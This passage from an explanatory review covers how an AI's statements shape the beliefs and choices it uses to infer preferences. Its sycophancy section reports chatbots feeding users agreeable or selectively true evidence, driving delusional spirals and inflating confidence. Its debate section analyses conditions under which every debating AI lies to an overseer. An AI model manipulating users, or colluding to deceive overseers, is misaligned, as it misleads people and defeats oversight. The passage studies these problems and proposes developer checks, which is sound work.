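An AI that assumes accurate beliefs throughout expects its statement to make no difference. It counts the two choices as separate pieces of evidence about a well-informed person. If they switch to the right box, the choices cancel out:

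P(bananas | left, right) = (0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.88 × 0.12) = 0.50

If they stay with the left box, the choices reinforce each other:

P(apples | left, left) = (0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.98

Under full acceptance, the first choice still carries no information, and the second comes from someone who now knows the contents:

P(bananas | left, right) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

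By the same sum, staying gives a probability of 0.88 that they prefer apples.

Suppose finally that the person has a 50% chance of accepting the statement and otherwise keeps their old belief. This makes no difference to people who already had the contents right. Someone who had them reversed takes the box with their preferred fruit with probability 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.50. The AI has four combinations to consider, all equally likely at the start:

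| Preference | Belief before the statement | Chance of left at first | Chance of then switching | Chance of then staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Correct | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Apples | Wrong way round | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bananas | Correct | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Bananas | Wrong way round | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a person who switches, the rows for bananas give 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.546, and the rows for apples give 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.166. The probability that they prefer bananas is therefore 0.546 / (0.546 + 0.166) = 0.77.

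For a person who stays, the rows for apples give 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.834, and the rows for bananas give 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.454. The probability that they prefer apples is 0.834 / (0.834 + 0.454) = 0.65.

| Listener model | Switches: probability of preferring bananas | Stays: probability of preferring apples |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs accurate throughout | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Full acceptance | 0.88 | 0.88 |
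| 50% chance of acceptance | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Statement ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The figures differ most for the person who stays. If there is a 50% chance that the person accepts what the AI says, a good part of the probability goes to someone who wants the banana, thinks it is in the left box and does not believe the AI. The accurate-belief model leaves out this possibility, so it assigns almost all the probability to a preference for apples.

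"50% acceptance" could also describe a person who is half convinced and gives each arrangement of the fruit a probability of 0.5. Both boxes then look equally good to them, so they also choose each with probability 0.50 and the table is unchanged. Further choices would distinguish the two cases, though asking the person where they think the banana is would be quicker. A person who rejected the statement would keep taking the same box most of the time, whereas a half-convinced person would keep choosing at random.

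### Epistemic friction

*Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (Obiso, Lai and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models a listener's resistance to new claims, which it calls friction. A claim's alignment is the share of situations the listener considers possible that fit both the claim and the evidence for it, and friction grows with 1 minus the alignment. If a listener considers ten situations possible and two of them fit both the claim and its evidence, alignment is 0.2 and friction is high. More evidence usually lowers friction, and the claim can then move from an open question to an accepted fact.

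To apply the idea to real conversations, Obiso and colleagues used recordings of people working in threes to find the weights of five coloured blocks with a balance scale. They represent a listener's belief and each utterance as lists of five numbers, one for each block. After an utterance u, the belief v becomes

v′ = v + min(β, α · s) · cos(v, u) · u

The cosine, cos(v, u), is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed, and s is its sign. The coefficients α and β set the strength of the update. This β is different from the softmax parameter.

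For example, suppose a listener believes that the red and blue blocks weigh 10 grams each, so v = [10, 10, 0, 0, 0]. Someone objects that the blue block may not weigh 10 grams, which gives u = [0, −10, 0, 0, 0]. The cosine between v and u is −0.71. With α and β both 1, the entry for the blue block falls from 10 to 2.93. This means the listener is now less committed to the belief that the blue block weighs 10 grams, not that they think it weighs 2.93 grams.

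Obiso and colleagues applied the formula to the quietest member of each of four groups, because other people's remarks would account for most of the changes in that person's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to three groups at a time and used it to predict the final beliefs in the fourth. When the model used only the last belief state, its typical error was between 2.2 and 2.9 grams in three groups and 7.7 grams in the other, where the conversation was shorter and sparser.

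This is weak evidence that the formula tracks individuals' beliefs. Every group found the same five correct weights, so a rule that always predicted those weights, regardless of the conversation, would have made no errors. The researchers also did not compare their model with any other.

The best-fitting coefficients, α = 5 and β = 2, are hard to interpret as resistance. With these values, an objection has up to two and a half times the effect of an equally relevant remark that agrees with the listener. Obiso and colleagues say that very low coefficients represent a listener who naively adopts every claim, but in their formula a coefficient near zero leaves the belief almost unchanged. A developer who wanted to model a stubborn user would need to check whether higher or lower coefficients make the belief harder to change.

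The method also assumes that people believe what they say, so it would count polite agreement as real acceptance. This mistake matters more when an assistant is trying to find out whether a user was convinced.

Some researchers think an AI should add friction to a discussion. *Mind the Gap* (2026) scores a conversation for signs of trouble, such as an exposed contradiction or uncertainty about whether the listener took in a point. The score helps the AI decide whether to interrupt with a question. In the offline implementation, the researchers set the value of each intervention by hand in a table. A diagnostic question is worth more when beliefs diverge, and an unnecessary interruption is worth little when they agree. Changing the weights in the score by 20% did not alter the main conclusions, but the values in the table are still the researchers' own judgement.

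### Explanation as model reconciliation

In the tea example, Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot worked around a person's mistaken idea of what it could do. Model reconciliation corrects the idea instead. Let M_R be the model the robot plans with, including its map, abilities and goals, and let M_H be what the person thinks that model is. A plan π that is best in M_R may look wasteful in M_H. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change E to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best one there too:

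C(π, M_H + E) ≤ C(π′, M_H + E) for every alternative plan π′

Suppose a robot searching a damaged building takes a long detour because rubble blocks a corridor. A commander whose map shows the corridor as open will think the robot has made a mistake. Telling the commander about the rubble is enough to explain the detour, even if the map is wrong in ten other places.

The framework assumes that the person adds E to their model without question. It also starts from the robot's view of the facts. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) states that the robot assumes its own model is correct and asks the person to change theirs, although the explanation may lead the person to discover that the robot was wrong.

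In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested such explanations in a simulated search and rescue task. They first checked whether people would explain plans this way themselves. Participants saw a robot's route and a teammate's outdated map, and marked the corrections they thought the teammate needed. The 12 who had no instructions about length mostly corrected every difference between the maps. Another 10 had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations contained only the corrections needed to show that the route was the best.

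In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on a map that might be wrong and had to say whether it was the best available. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The large majority of answers given after an explanation were correct. But these results cover only players who had asked for an explanation, so they do not show how much the explanations helped.

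A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects, but it then takes a worse route. In the same study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. The cost rose to 8.5 for routes that needed one correction and to 16 for routes that already looked best on the commander's map. Players still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route looked best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to players' caution and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route.

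The method helps the robot infer a person's preferences because it removes one explanation for their disapproval. A commander who rejects the detour before hearing about the rubble may simply have a bad map. If they accept the correction and still reject the detour, they probably care about something the robot's cost function leaves out, such as staying within radio range.

To choose the right correction, a robot needs to know what the person believes. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), a robot that starts without this knowledge explains itself in rounds, learning about the person's model from their response to each explanation. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, by Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), the user can ask for the reasons behind a decision, the AI can give supporting arguments, and either can offer a counterargument. The conversation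 ends when the user has no more questions or objections and says that they understand.

Vasileiou and colleagues deliberately use "understand" where other systems use "agree". The user has a set of statements representing what they think the AI knows, and the dialogue succeeds when the AI's decision follows logically from that set, whether or not the user agrees with the decision. A listener model that separates understanding from agreement can represent someone who says "I see why you recommended that, but I still don't want it". A model with only acceptance and rejection would have to classify this person as unconvinced about the facts.

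### When explanations improve the person's feedback

In model reconciliation, information flows mainly from the robot to the person. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a game in which the robots also have to learn what the person wants. A human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. Their possible goals are saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the area and collecting resources. The commander knows how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100, and the scouts start by assuming 25% for each.

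In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts interpret the answer in two steps:

- They assume that the commander is more likely to accept a route the more it helps with important goals. The probability of acceptance follows the softmax rule.
- They assume that the commander is also trying to teach them. An answer is therefore more probable if it would move the scouts' estimate closer to the true percentages than the other possible answers would.

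The second assumption resembles the one behind Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot, and it also works best when the commander understands what the scouts currently think.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the game and analysed 45 from each. In one version the scouts only proposed routes. In another they added a sentence about the main benefit, and in the third they also described the costs and their current estimate of the commander's goals. The scouts used the same method to learn from participants' answers in all three versions, so any difference in what they learned had to come from the answers.

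Yuan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. This τ does not measure trust. The scouts' ranking of the goals scored 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If there were no ties, about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals were in the right order. The difference between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant.

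The researchers also asked the commanders what they thought the scouts' estimates were. Commanders who saw only proposals were no better at guessing these at the end of the game than at the beginning, so watching what a robot does was not enough for people to work out what it believed about them. Both groups that received explanations improved, and the group with full explanations did best.

This is the clearest experimental evidence here that talking to people can make their choices more informative, but it has limits. The researchers removed 13 outliers from the 148 people who had passed the attention checks. Full explanations lengthened the average game from 21 to 32 minutes, and explanations made no significant difference to how much people trusted the scouts. More importantly for preference inference, the researchers gave each participant a set of percentages to pursue, so nobody had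 to discover what they wanted or change their mind about it.

### Reasoning together about what to do

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, want people to bring their own values into the discussion and examine them. They build on formal models of argument, which represent beliefs as statements instead of probabilities:

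- A belief base is the set of statements from which a participant can build arguments.
- An argument leads from some of these statements to a claim.
- Two arguments attack each other if their claims conflict.
- An attack succeeds, and becomes a defeat, unless the attacking argument is less preferred than its target.
- A claim is established if an argument for it survives once all the defeats have been taken into account.

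In the main example, an assistant knows a user's budget and preferred weather and landscape. It suggests a week at a beach resort in either Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, replies that Amnesty International has reported unethical labour practices in Dubai.

Two arguments, one for each resort, initially attack each other because the user can take only one holiday. Both have the same form: in these circumstances, this action would achieve a goal and promote a value, here pleasure. Each standard form of argument has critical questions that point to its possible weaknesses. This form has sixteen, including whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would damage some other value. The user's reply indicates that going to Dubai would damage another value, which defeats the argument for Dubai and leaves the one for Miami.

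Without the question, the assistant might have concluded from the choice that the user likes Miami's weather. Instead, it has learned that the user cares about labour practices, which it can apply to other destinations. It has also learned which belief the choice depends on. The user's argument relies on an expert source, and this form of argument has critical questions too, so either the user or the assistant could check whether the report is accurate and up to date.

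Most earlier work on formal dialogue concerns persuasion, in which one participant wins if the other gives in. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues prefer inquiry, in which both try to find the right answer. In an inquiry, participants may attack their own arguments, which a persuader has no reason to do. They can also combine what they know into an argument that neither could have made alone. An AI that tries to persuade might get the user to accept Dubai without learning why the user hesitated.

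A user may also revise their values during an inquiry. In another example, someone wants abortion to be illegal because they believe all humans have a right to life. If they also support the death penalty, the AI can point out the conflict. They might then limit the right to people who have not taken a life. The AI's job is to explore the possible positions with them without pushing them towards one.

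The proposal is a research programme and reports no tests on people. Its hoped-for logical guarantees depend on participants being honest and putting forward every relevant argument the rules allow. The proposal also acknowledges that researchers still have to formalise how beliefs change when somebody exposes a contradiction. The rules therefore determine which claims a discussion establishes, but not whether the user believes them afterwards. An AI that needs to predict the user's next choice would still need a listener model.

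### Alignment dialogues

Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, consider assistants that help people exercise more or eat better. Past behaviour is a poor guide for such assistants, because their users want to change it. They distinguish three mismatches:

- The assistant's support does not fit what the user needs or wants.
- The assistant's model of the user does not fit how users see themselves.
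- What the user does is not what they would like to do.

In one example, John asks the assistant to remind him about his exercise schedule but later tires of it. The assistant asks whether he has lost his motivation. He says he has not but would like more variety, and asks for swimming. An assistant that only saw him ignore reminders might have inferred that he no longer cared about exercise.

The discussion usually begins with the immediate problem, such as moving a training session. If addressing that problem is not enough, the assistant can ask about the user's deeper reasons and update its model of those reasons. Chen and colleagues explicitly allow for users' goals to change, so a model that was once correct can become outdated.

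Thirteen adults in two focus groups discussed six written scenarios with sample conversations. Many of their comments were about how the assistant's remarks would make them feel, and some said they would feel judged or guilty if it pointed out a missed goal. Several found the assistant's questions about their values confusing, especially when they came suddenly. Participants wanted empathy, alternatives and factual explanations, and they often asked why the system could not simply learn from their behaviour.

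These reactions matter for a listener model because a question can affect people too. Someone who hears "Are you no longer motivated?" as an accusation may defend themselves instead of giving their real reason. The focus groups cannot show how often this happens, because participants only read conversations between an assistant and a fictional user.

### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

The frameworks that researchers have tried out in live interaction with people all keep preferences fixed:

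| Framework | Evidence from people | Can preferences change? |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 22 people wrote explanations and 27 judged routes | No |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | A user study of the dialogues | No, but users may still disagree |
| Yuan and colleagues | 135 people played the game | No, the researchers assigned them |
| Obiso and colleagues | Recordings of four groups, with no AI taking part | No |
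| Chen and colleagues | 13 people discussed written conversations | Yes |
| Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues | None | Yes |

One reason may be that fixed preferences make an experiment much easier to score. Yuan and colleagues could compare the scouts' estimates with percentages that the researchers had chosen. If participants had been free to reconsider their goals, a gap between the estimates and those percentages could have meant either that the scouts had learned badly or that a participant had changed their mind.

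An AI faces the same difficulty with a single user. To allow for changing preferences, a framework needs another term, P(R₂ | R₁, m), for the probability that a statement m changes the person's reward function from R₁ to R₂. In the two-box example, a person who switches to the right box may have learned where the banana is, or the conversation may have given them a taste for bananas. The choice is the same in both cases, but the explanation affects how the AI should interpret the person's earlier choices. If only the belief changed, those choices are still evidence about what the person wants, once the AI accounts for what they believed then, but if the preference changed, they are evidence about a preference the person no longer has.

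The AI can ask the person what they had expected to find in the left box. If they say "a banana", they probably wanted one all along. If they say "an apple", the AI has reason to think their taste has changed, and it should check before relying on what they chose in the past.

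## When the AI's answers mislead the person whose preferences it is inferring

The listener models in the previous section describe how people respond to an AI's statements, which were true in most of the examples. An AI can also mislead people by inventing evidence or by mentioning only the true facts that suit it. If it then infers their preferences from their behavior, it may mistake the effects of its own statements for what they want.

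Sycophancy is a bias towards agreeing with users. RLHF encourages it because users often rate agreeable answers highly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) mention almost 300 documented cases of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. They ask whether sycophancy could do this even to somebody who reasons perfectly.

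### A conversation with a flattering chatbot

In their model, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood.
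3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, whether or not the report is true. Otherwise, it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The size of the update depends on how the user thinks the bot chooses its reports. A trusting user assumes that π is 0.

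A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs if the user becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within a set number of rounds. Chandra and colleagues started users at 50% confidence and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π.

For a trusting user, each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The user therefore reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood after hearing 12 more reports for it than against it. An impartial bot rarely produces such an imbalance. A sycophantic bot is much more likely to produce one, because a user who leans towards the falsehood states it more often and so hears more support for it. This happens without the bot aiming to convince the user of any particular claim.

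At π = 1, the bot only echoed the user, and half of the simulated users ended up in a catastrophic spiral. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. A bot that invented reports at random also caused some spirals, but always fewer than a sycophantic bot with the same π.

### Two remedies that help only partly

One remedy is to stop the bot from saying anything false, but a sycophantic bot can still choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one true piece supports this false claim is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so a bot with π = 1 supports it 64% of the time without lying. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, the next report is more likely to strengthen that belief than to weaken it.

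One can use the paper's settings to calculate the chance that a trusting user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood in a conversation with no time limit. The chance within 100 rounds is somewhat lower in most cases.

| Share of sycophantic replies | Bot may invent evidence | Bot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

The other remedy is to warn users. An informed user starts out treating every value of π as equally likely, then infers π and the truth about vaccines together. On average, these users learned how sycophantic the bot was. When it flattered them nearly all the time, they discounted its reports, and their confidence about vaccines stayed close to 50%.

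Warnings made spirals much rarer. The paper's chart for informed users goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for trusting users, according to the trade news site PPC Land. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot. It fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because constant flattery is easy to notice. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of π between 0.5 and 0.7 for several leading models as a rough guide to real systems.

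Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem. Informed users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic bot that shared only selected true facts than to one that invented evidence, probably because selecting facts leaves fewer statistical signs of flattery.

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist spiraling. This limit applies only to people who take the bot's reports seriously, since someone who ignores the bot cannot spiral. The simulated users also have no other source of information. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a later model that accounts for how genuine outside sources are and how much a user loves flattery. In that model, opinion can settle on either of two interpretations, one of them delusional.

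Real conversations provide some evidence that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs in which users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. The better fit does not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions, because both sides may have been responding to the same topic.

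### Why agreeable evidence creates confidence without knowledge

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study an AI that generates examples as if the user's hypothesis were true. The user treats the examples as a fair sample of the world. This mistake is a form of selection neglect, or taking evidence at face value without considering how it was chosen.

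Suppose a user has seen the numbers 2-4-6 and wants to know the rule behind them. The correct rule is "any even numbers", but the user gives it a probability of only 0.2 and gives 0.8 to "even numbers that go up by two". Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two.

An unbiased AI would show a sequence such as 2-8-14 nine times out of ten, which would immediately rule out the narrow hypothesis. A sycophantic AI waits for the user to state a hypothesis and then picks a sequence that fits it. A user who says "up by two" might see 8-10-12, and their confidence rises to

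0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98

A second example of the same kind raises it above 0.99, although the AI would have produced such examples whatever the real rule was.

Batista and Griffiths prove that users as a group make no progress. Let d₀ be the original evidence, h* the hypothesis the user states and d₁ the AI's example. If users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, then

average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

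The overall chance of seeing d₁ is Σ P(d₁ | h*) · P(h* | d₀), which is also the denominator when the user applies Bayes' rule. The two cancel when the user's updated belief is averaged over all possible d₁, leaving the original belief. In the example, 82% of users see a sequence that goes up by two and raise their confidence in the narrow rule to 0.98. The other 18% see a sequence that does not and drop the rule. The average confidence is still 0.80, but most users are now more confident in the wrong answer.

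### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who each tried to discover the rule behind 2-4-6 with the help of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The researchers randomly varied how the AI chose the later sequences.

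| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth version, the AI praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Praise alone was no worse for discovery than the chatbot's default behaviour, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone.

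The result for confidence is stronger than the result for discovery. Participants gained confidence when the AI's answers fit their hypothesis and lost confidence when the answers contradicted it, a highly significant difference. The difference in discovery between those two groups could have been due to chance. The largest difference in discovery, between participants who saw random sequences and those who used the default chatbot, came from an exploratory comparison.

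The random group also had the most missing confidence ratings, 16.1% compared with 1.8% in the group that saw fitting sequences. The task took about five minutes and had low stakes, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that beliefs about politics or social life may respond differently. The default chatbot may also have been trying to help participants verify their hypotheses rather than to please them, but the effect on their beliefs would be the same.

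### Counting the AI's influence as the person's wish

Neither Chandra and colleagues nor Batista and Griffiths tried to infer anyone's preferences. The inference below draws on their models, but neither study tested it.

In the example of the two boxes, the left box holds an apple and the right box a banana. Suppose a person doesn't know which is which and points to the left box at random. The AI guesses that they like apples. Before they open the box, it assures them that their favourite fruit is inside, then asks them to confirm their choice.

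If the person believes the AI, they choose the left box again with probability 0.88, whether they prefer apples or bananas. The two choices are therefore not evidence of their taste, and the probability that they prefer apples should stay at 0.50. An AI that treats the choices as independent evidence from a well-informed person raises that probability to 0.98. A third choice of the left box would raise it above 0.99.

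The AI based its assurance on its own guess, so the assurance added no information about what the person wanted. When the person acted on it, their choice reflected the AI's guess. If the AI had truthfully told the person what was in the boxes, it would have learned something from their next choice.

The same problem can affect RLHF if raters discuss an answer with the AI before judging it. If the AI talks a rater out of a valid criticism, the rater gives a higher score, and training then reinforces both the answer and the way the AI defended it. This would be a conversational form of the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe.

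More observations of the person's choices may not reveal the error. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options but misperceives some of the results. If an option succeeds with probability μ, and the user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, they experience a success rate of

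ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal on half of all visits, and a diner always recognises a good meal but remembers half of the bad ones as good. To this diner, 75% of the meals seem good, so their choices are statistically identical to those of an accurate diner whose restaurant serves good meals 75% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which diner is which. An assistant that talks someone into a better opinion of half their bad meals would have the same effect as the first diner's faulty memory (v = 0.5).

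Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which people dismiss bad results more readily the more they expect good ones. An observer can detect this bias by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased person who was initially confident keeps choosing it. The test does not work for every fixed bias, and most developers would not want to arrange a series of failures for their users.

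### How far conversation moves real people

The inference matters in practice only if talking with an AI changes people's beliefs or choices enough to distort the data. The best evidence that it can is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash bonuses, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control chat did. The AIs raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after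 talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when an AI or a human was giving them false information. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' feeling that the other party had made things up was 0.05.

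In the fourth experiment, participants chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AIs' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When the donors received another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, neither talking to the AI nor talking to a fundraiser had a detectable effect on their donations, and the two groups did not detectably differ. An assistant that had taken the first donation as a sign of lasting commitment to the charity would have been wrong about many donors.

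The researchers had told the AIs to persuade, so the results show how conversation can influence people but don't measure how much an ordinary assistant influences its users. They also don't separate changes in belief from changes in preference. A participant might have given more because they learned what a donation achieves or because they came to care more about children abroad.

### Debate between AIs

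If one AI can mislead people by selecting evidence, a second AI could present the evidence the first left out. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses such debates for a listener with selection neglect.

The AIs know the correct answer to a question and the human does not. The human gives each possible answer a score and assigns it a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Each piece of evidence for an answer adds 1 to its score if the answer is false and 1 + λ if it is true, where λ is positive if the truth is easier to support. The human never asks why an AI chose a particular piece of evidence.

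Each AI wants the human to choose its answer. It also gives a small weight, ε, to whether the human is right. If ε is negative, the AI slightly prefers the human to be wrong.

A single AI may have a reason to lie even if ε is positive. Suppose that the human initially gives the true answer a probability of 10% and a false one 90%, so their scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. With λ = 0.2, one piece of evidence adds only 1.2 to the true answer's score, and the human would still choose the false one. Since the human will be wrong whichever answer the AI supports, an AI that can present only one piece does better by supporting the false answer, which the human will choose. This holds however much weight the AI gives to the human being right.

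In a debate, n AIs commit to answers one after another, and each sees the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human must accept that answer. If they disagree, each AI presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds before the human chooses. The AIs that backed the winning answer share the reward, so each gets more when fewer AIs backed it.

With two possible answers, the result depends on whether the number of AIs is even or odd:

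| | Even number of AIs | Odd number of AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth easier to support, AIs prefer the human to be wrong | All give the true answer | All give the false answer |
| Truth harder to support, AIs prefer the human to be right | All give the false answer | All give the true answer |

An even number of AIs can help, as the case of two AIs shows. If the first AI lies, the second can tell the truth. Each side then presents the same number of pieces of evidence, and the truth wins because its evidence is slightly stronger. The second AI gets the whole reward, which it would have to share if it joined the lie. The first AI foresees this, so it tells the truth.

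With three AIs, the majority always wins, so the strength of the evidence no longer matters. If the first two disagree, the third can make either side win and gets half the reward in both cases, so it chooses based on its slight preference for the human to be wrong. The first two foresee this, so all three lie.

According to this reasoning, a developer who trusts that the truth is easier to support should use an even number of AIs, and one who trusts the AIs' goodwill should use an odd number. But a developer who misjudges which assumption is safer can make every AI lie. In every case in the table, the AIs agree from the start, so no debate takes place, and the human hears no evidence and cannot tell whether their shared answer is true.

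The result also assumes that λ and ε are small, that the AIs calculate every later move perfectly, and that they can always find more evidence for either side. Sornwanee reports no experiments. The result is further limited for preference inference because the questions have correct answers that the AIs already know. A debate could help a commuter learn which train is punctual, but the AIs would still have to find out how much the commuter cares about arriving on time.

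### When the AI adopts the user's mistake

False beliefs can also pass from the user to the AI. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy occurs when an AI gives a user's claim more weight as evidence than it deserves. On this view, the AI is right to update its answer in response to the claim, but it updates too much.

Researchers gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, and did so more often when it came from a source that seemed more credible. It made little difference whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer, which counts against the idea that they were simply trying to please the user.

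A model that resists users' suggestions may also resist correction. In a test that included questions the models had initially got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions that made a model less sycophantic also made it less likely to accept good information. When researchers disabled 1,000 internal weights that supported sycophancy in two smaller models, the models also updated less on information from reliable sources.

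An AI that adopted a user's false beliefs would undermine the methods in the earlier sections, although Shapira and colleagues do not study preference inference. Those methods detect a mistake by comparing what a person believes with what is true. If a user says that the closed noodle shop is open and the AI accepts this, the AI makes the same mistake. The accurate-belief assumption then seems to hold, and the AI may send the user to the shop. It may also repeat the claim to the user, who could take this as independent confirmation. A safer design stores "the user believes that the shop is open" separately from "the shop is open".

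### Checks for developers

A developer cannot remove an AI's influence from a choice without knowing what the person believed and chose beforehand. Several checks can provide this information or reveal that an AI is selecting its evidence:

- Record the person's relevant beliefs and first choice before the AI gives its view, then ask again afterwards. Keep a log of what the AI said in between.
- Give the AI the same question from users with opposite opinions. If it offers each of them different evidence, it is fitting the evidence to the user.
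- In some conversations, choose the evidence by a rule that ignores the user's opinion, as Batista and Griffiths did with random sequences. If people's choices then differ from those after ordinary conversations, the AI's selection is affecting them.
- Test the AI with a suggestible user before release. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) uses Spiral-Bench, in which a simulated user of this kind talks to a model for 20 turns. The simulation can expose bad answers but cannot measure their effect on people.
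- Measure responses to users' false claims and to reliable corrections together. Otherwise, a developer may mistake stubbornness for good judgement.
- Ask about important choices again weeks or months later. The donation experiment suggests that some apparent preferences will have disappeared.
- Set a limit on how far and how fast the system may change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring this against how their preferences would have developed under a baseline system, which the developer has to choose.

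A before-and-after comparison also needs a control group, because people may change their answers for other reasons. Suppose 50% of users choose the train before talking to an assistant about their commute and 70% choose it afterwards. In a control group that talks about something else, the share rises from 50% to 54%. The conversation about commuting then accounts for about 16 of the 20 percentage points.

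Accurate information about the timetable should change some people's choices, so those 16 points are not necessarily an error. The developer has to compare users' new beliefs with the real timetable. If the beliefs have become more accurate, the later choices are better evidence of what people want. If they have become less accurate, the developer should rely on the earlier choices or model the effect of the AI's statements.

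## Deciding which beliefs count when acting for the person

Correctly inferring what a person wants and which of their beliefs is false does not settle how an AI should act for them. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, someone values smoking because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health, and would not smoke without this belief. He asks whether an AI should help this person smoke, and leaves the question to future work by engineers and philosophers.

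Suppose the smoker asks a shopping assistant for a monthly delivery of cigarettes. The assistant has three options:

- It can place the order, as the smoker asks.
- It can refuse, acting on the smoker's informed preference, which is what they would want if their relevant beliefs were true.
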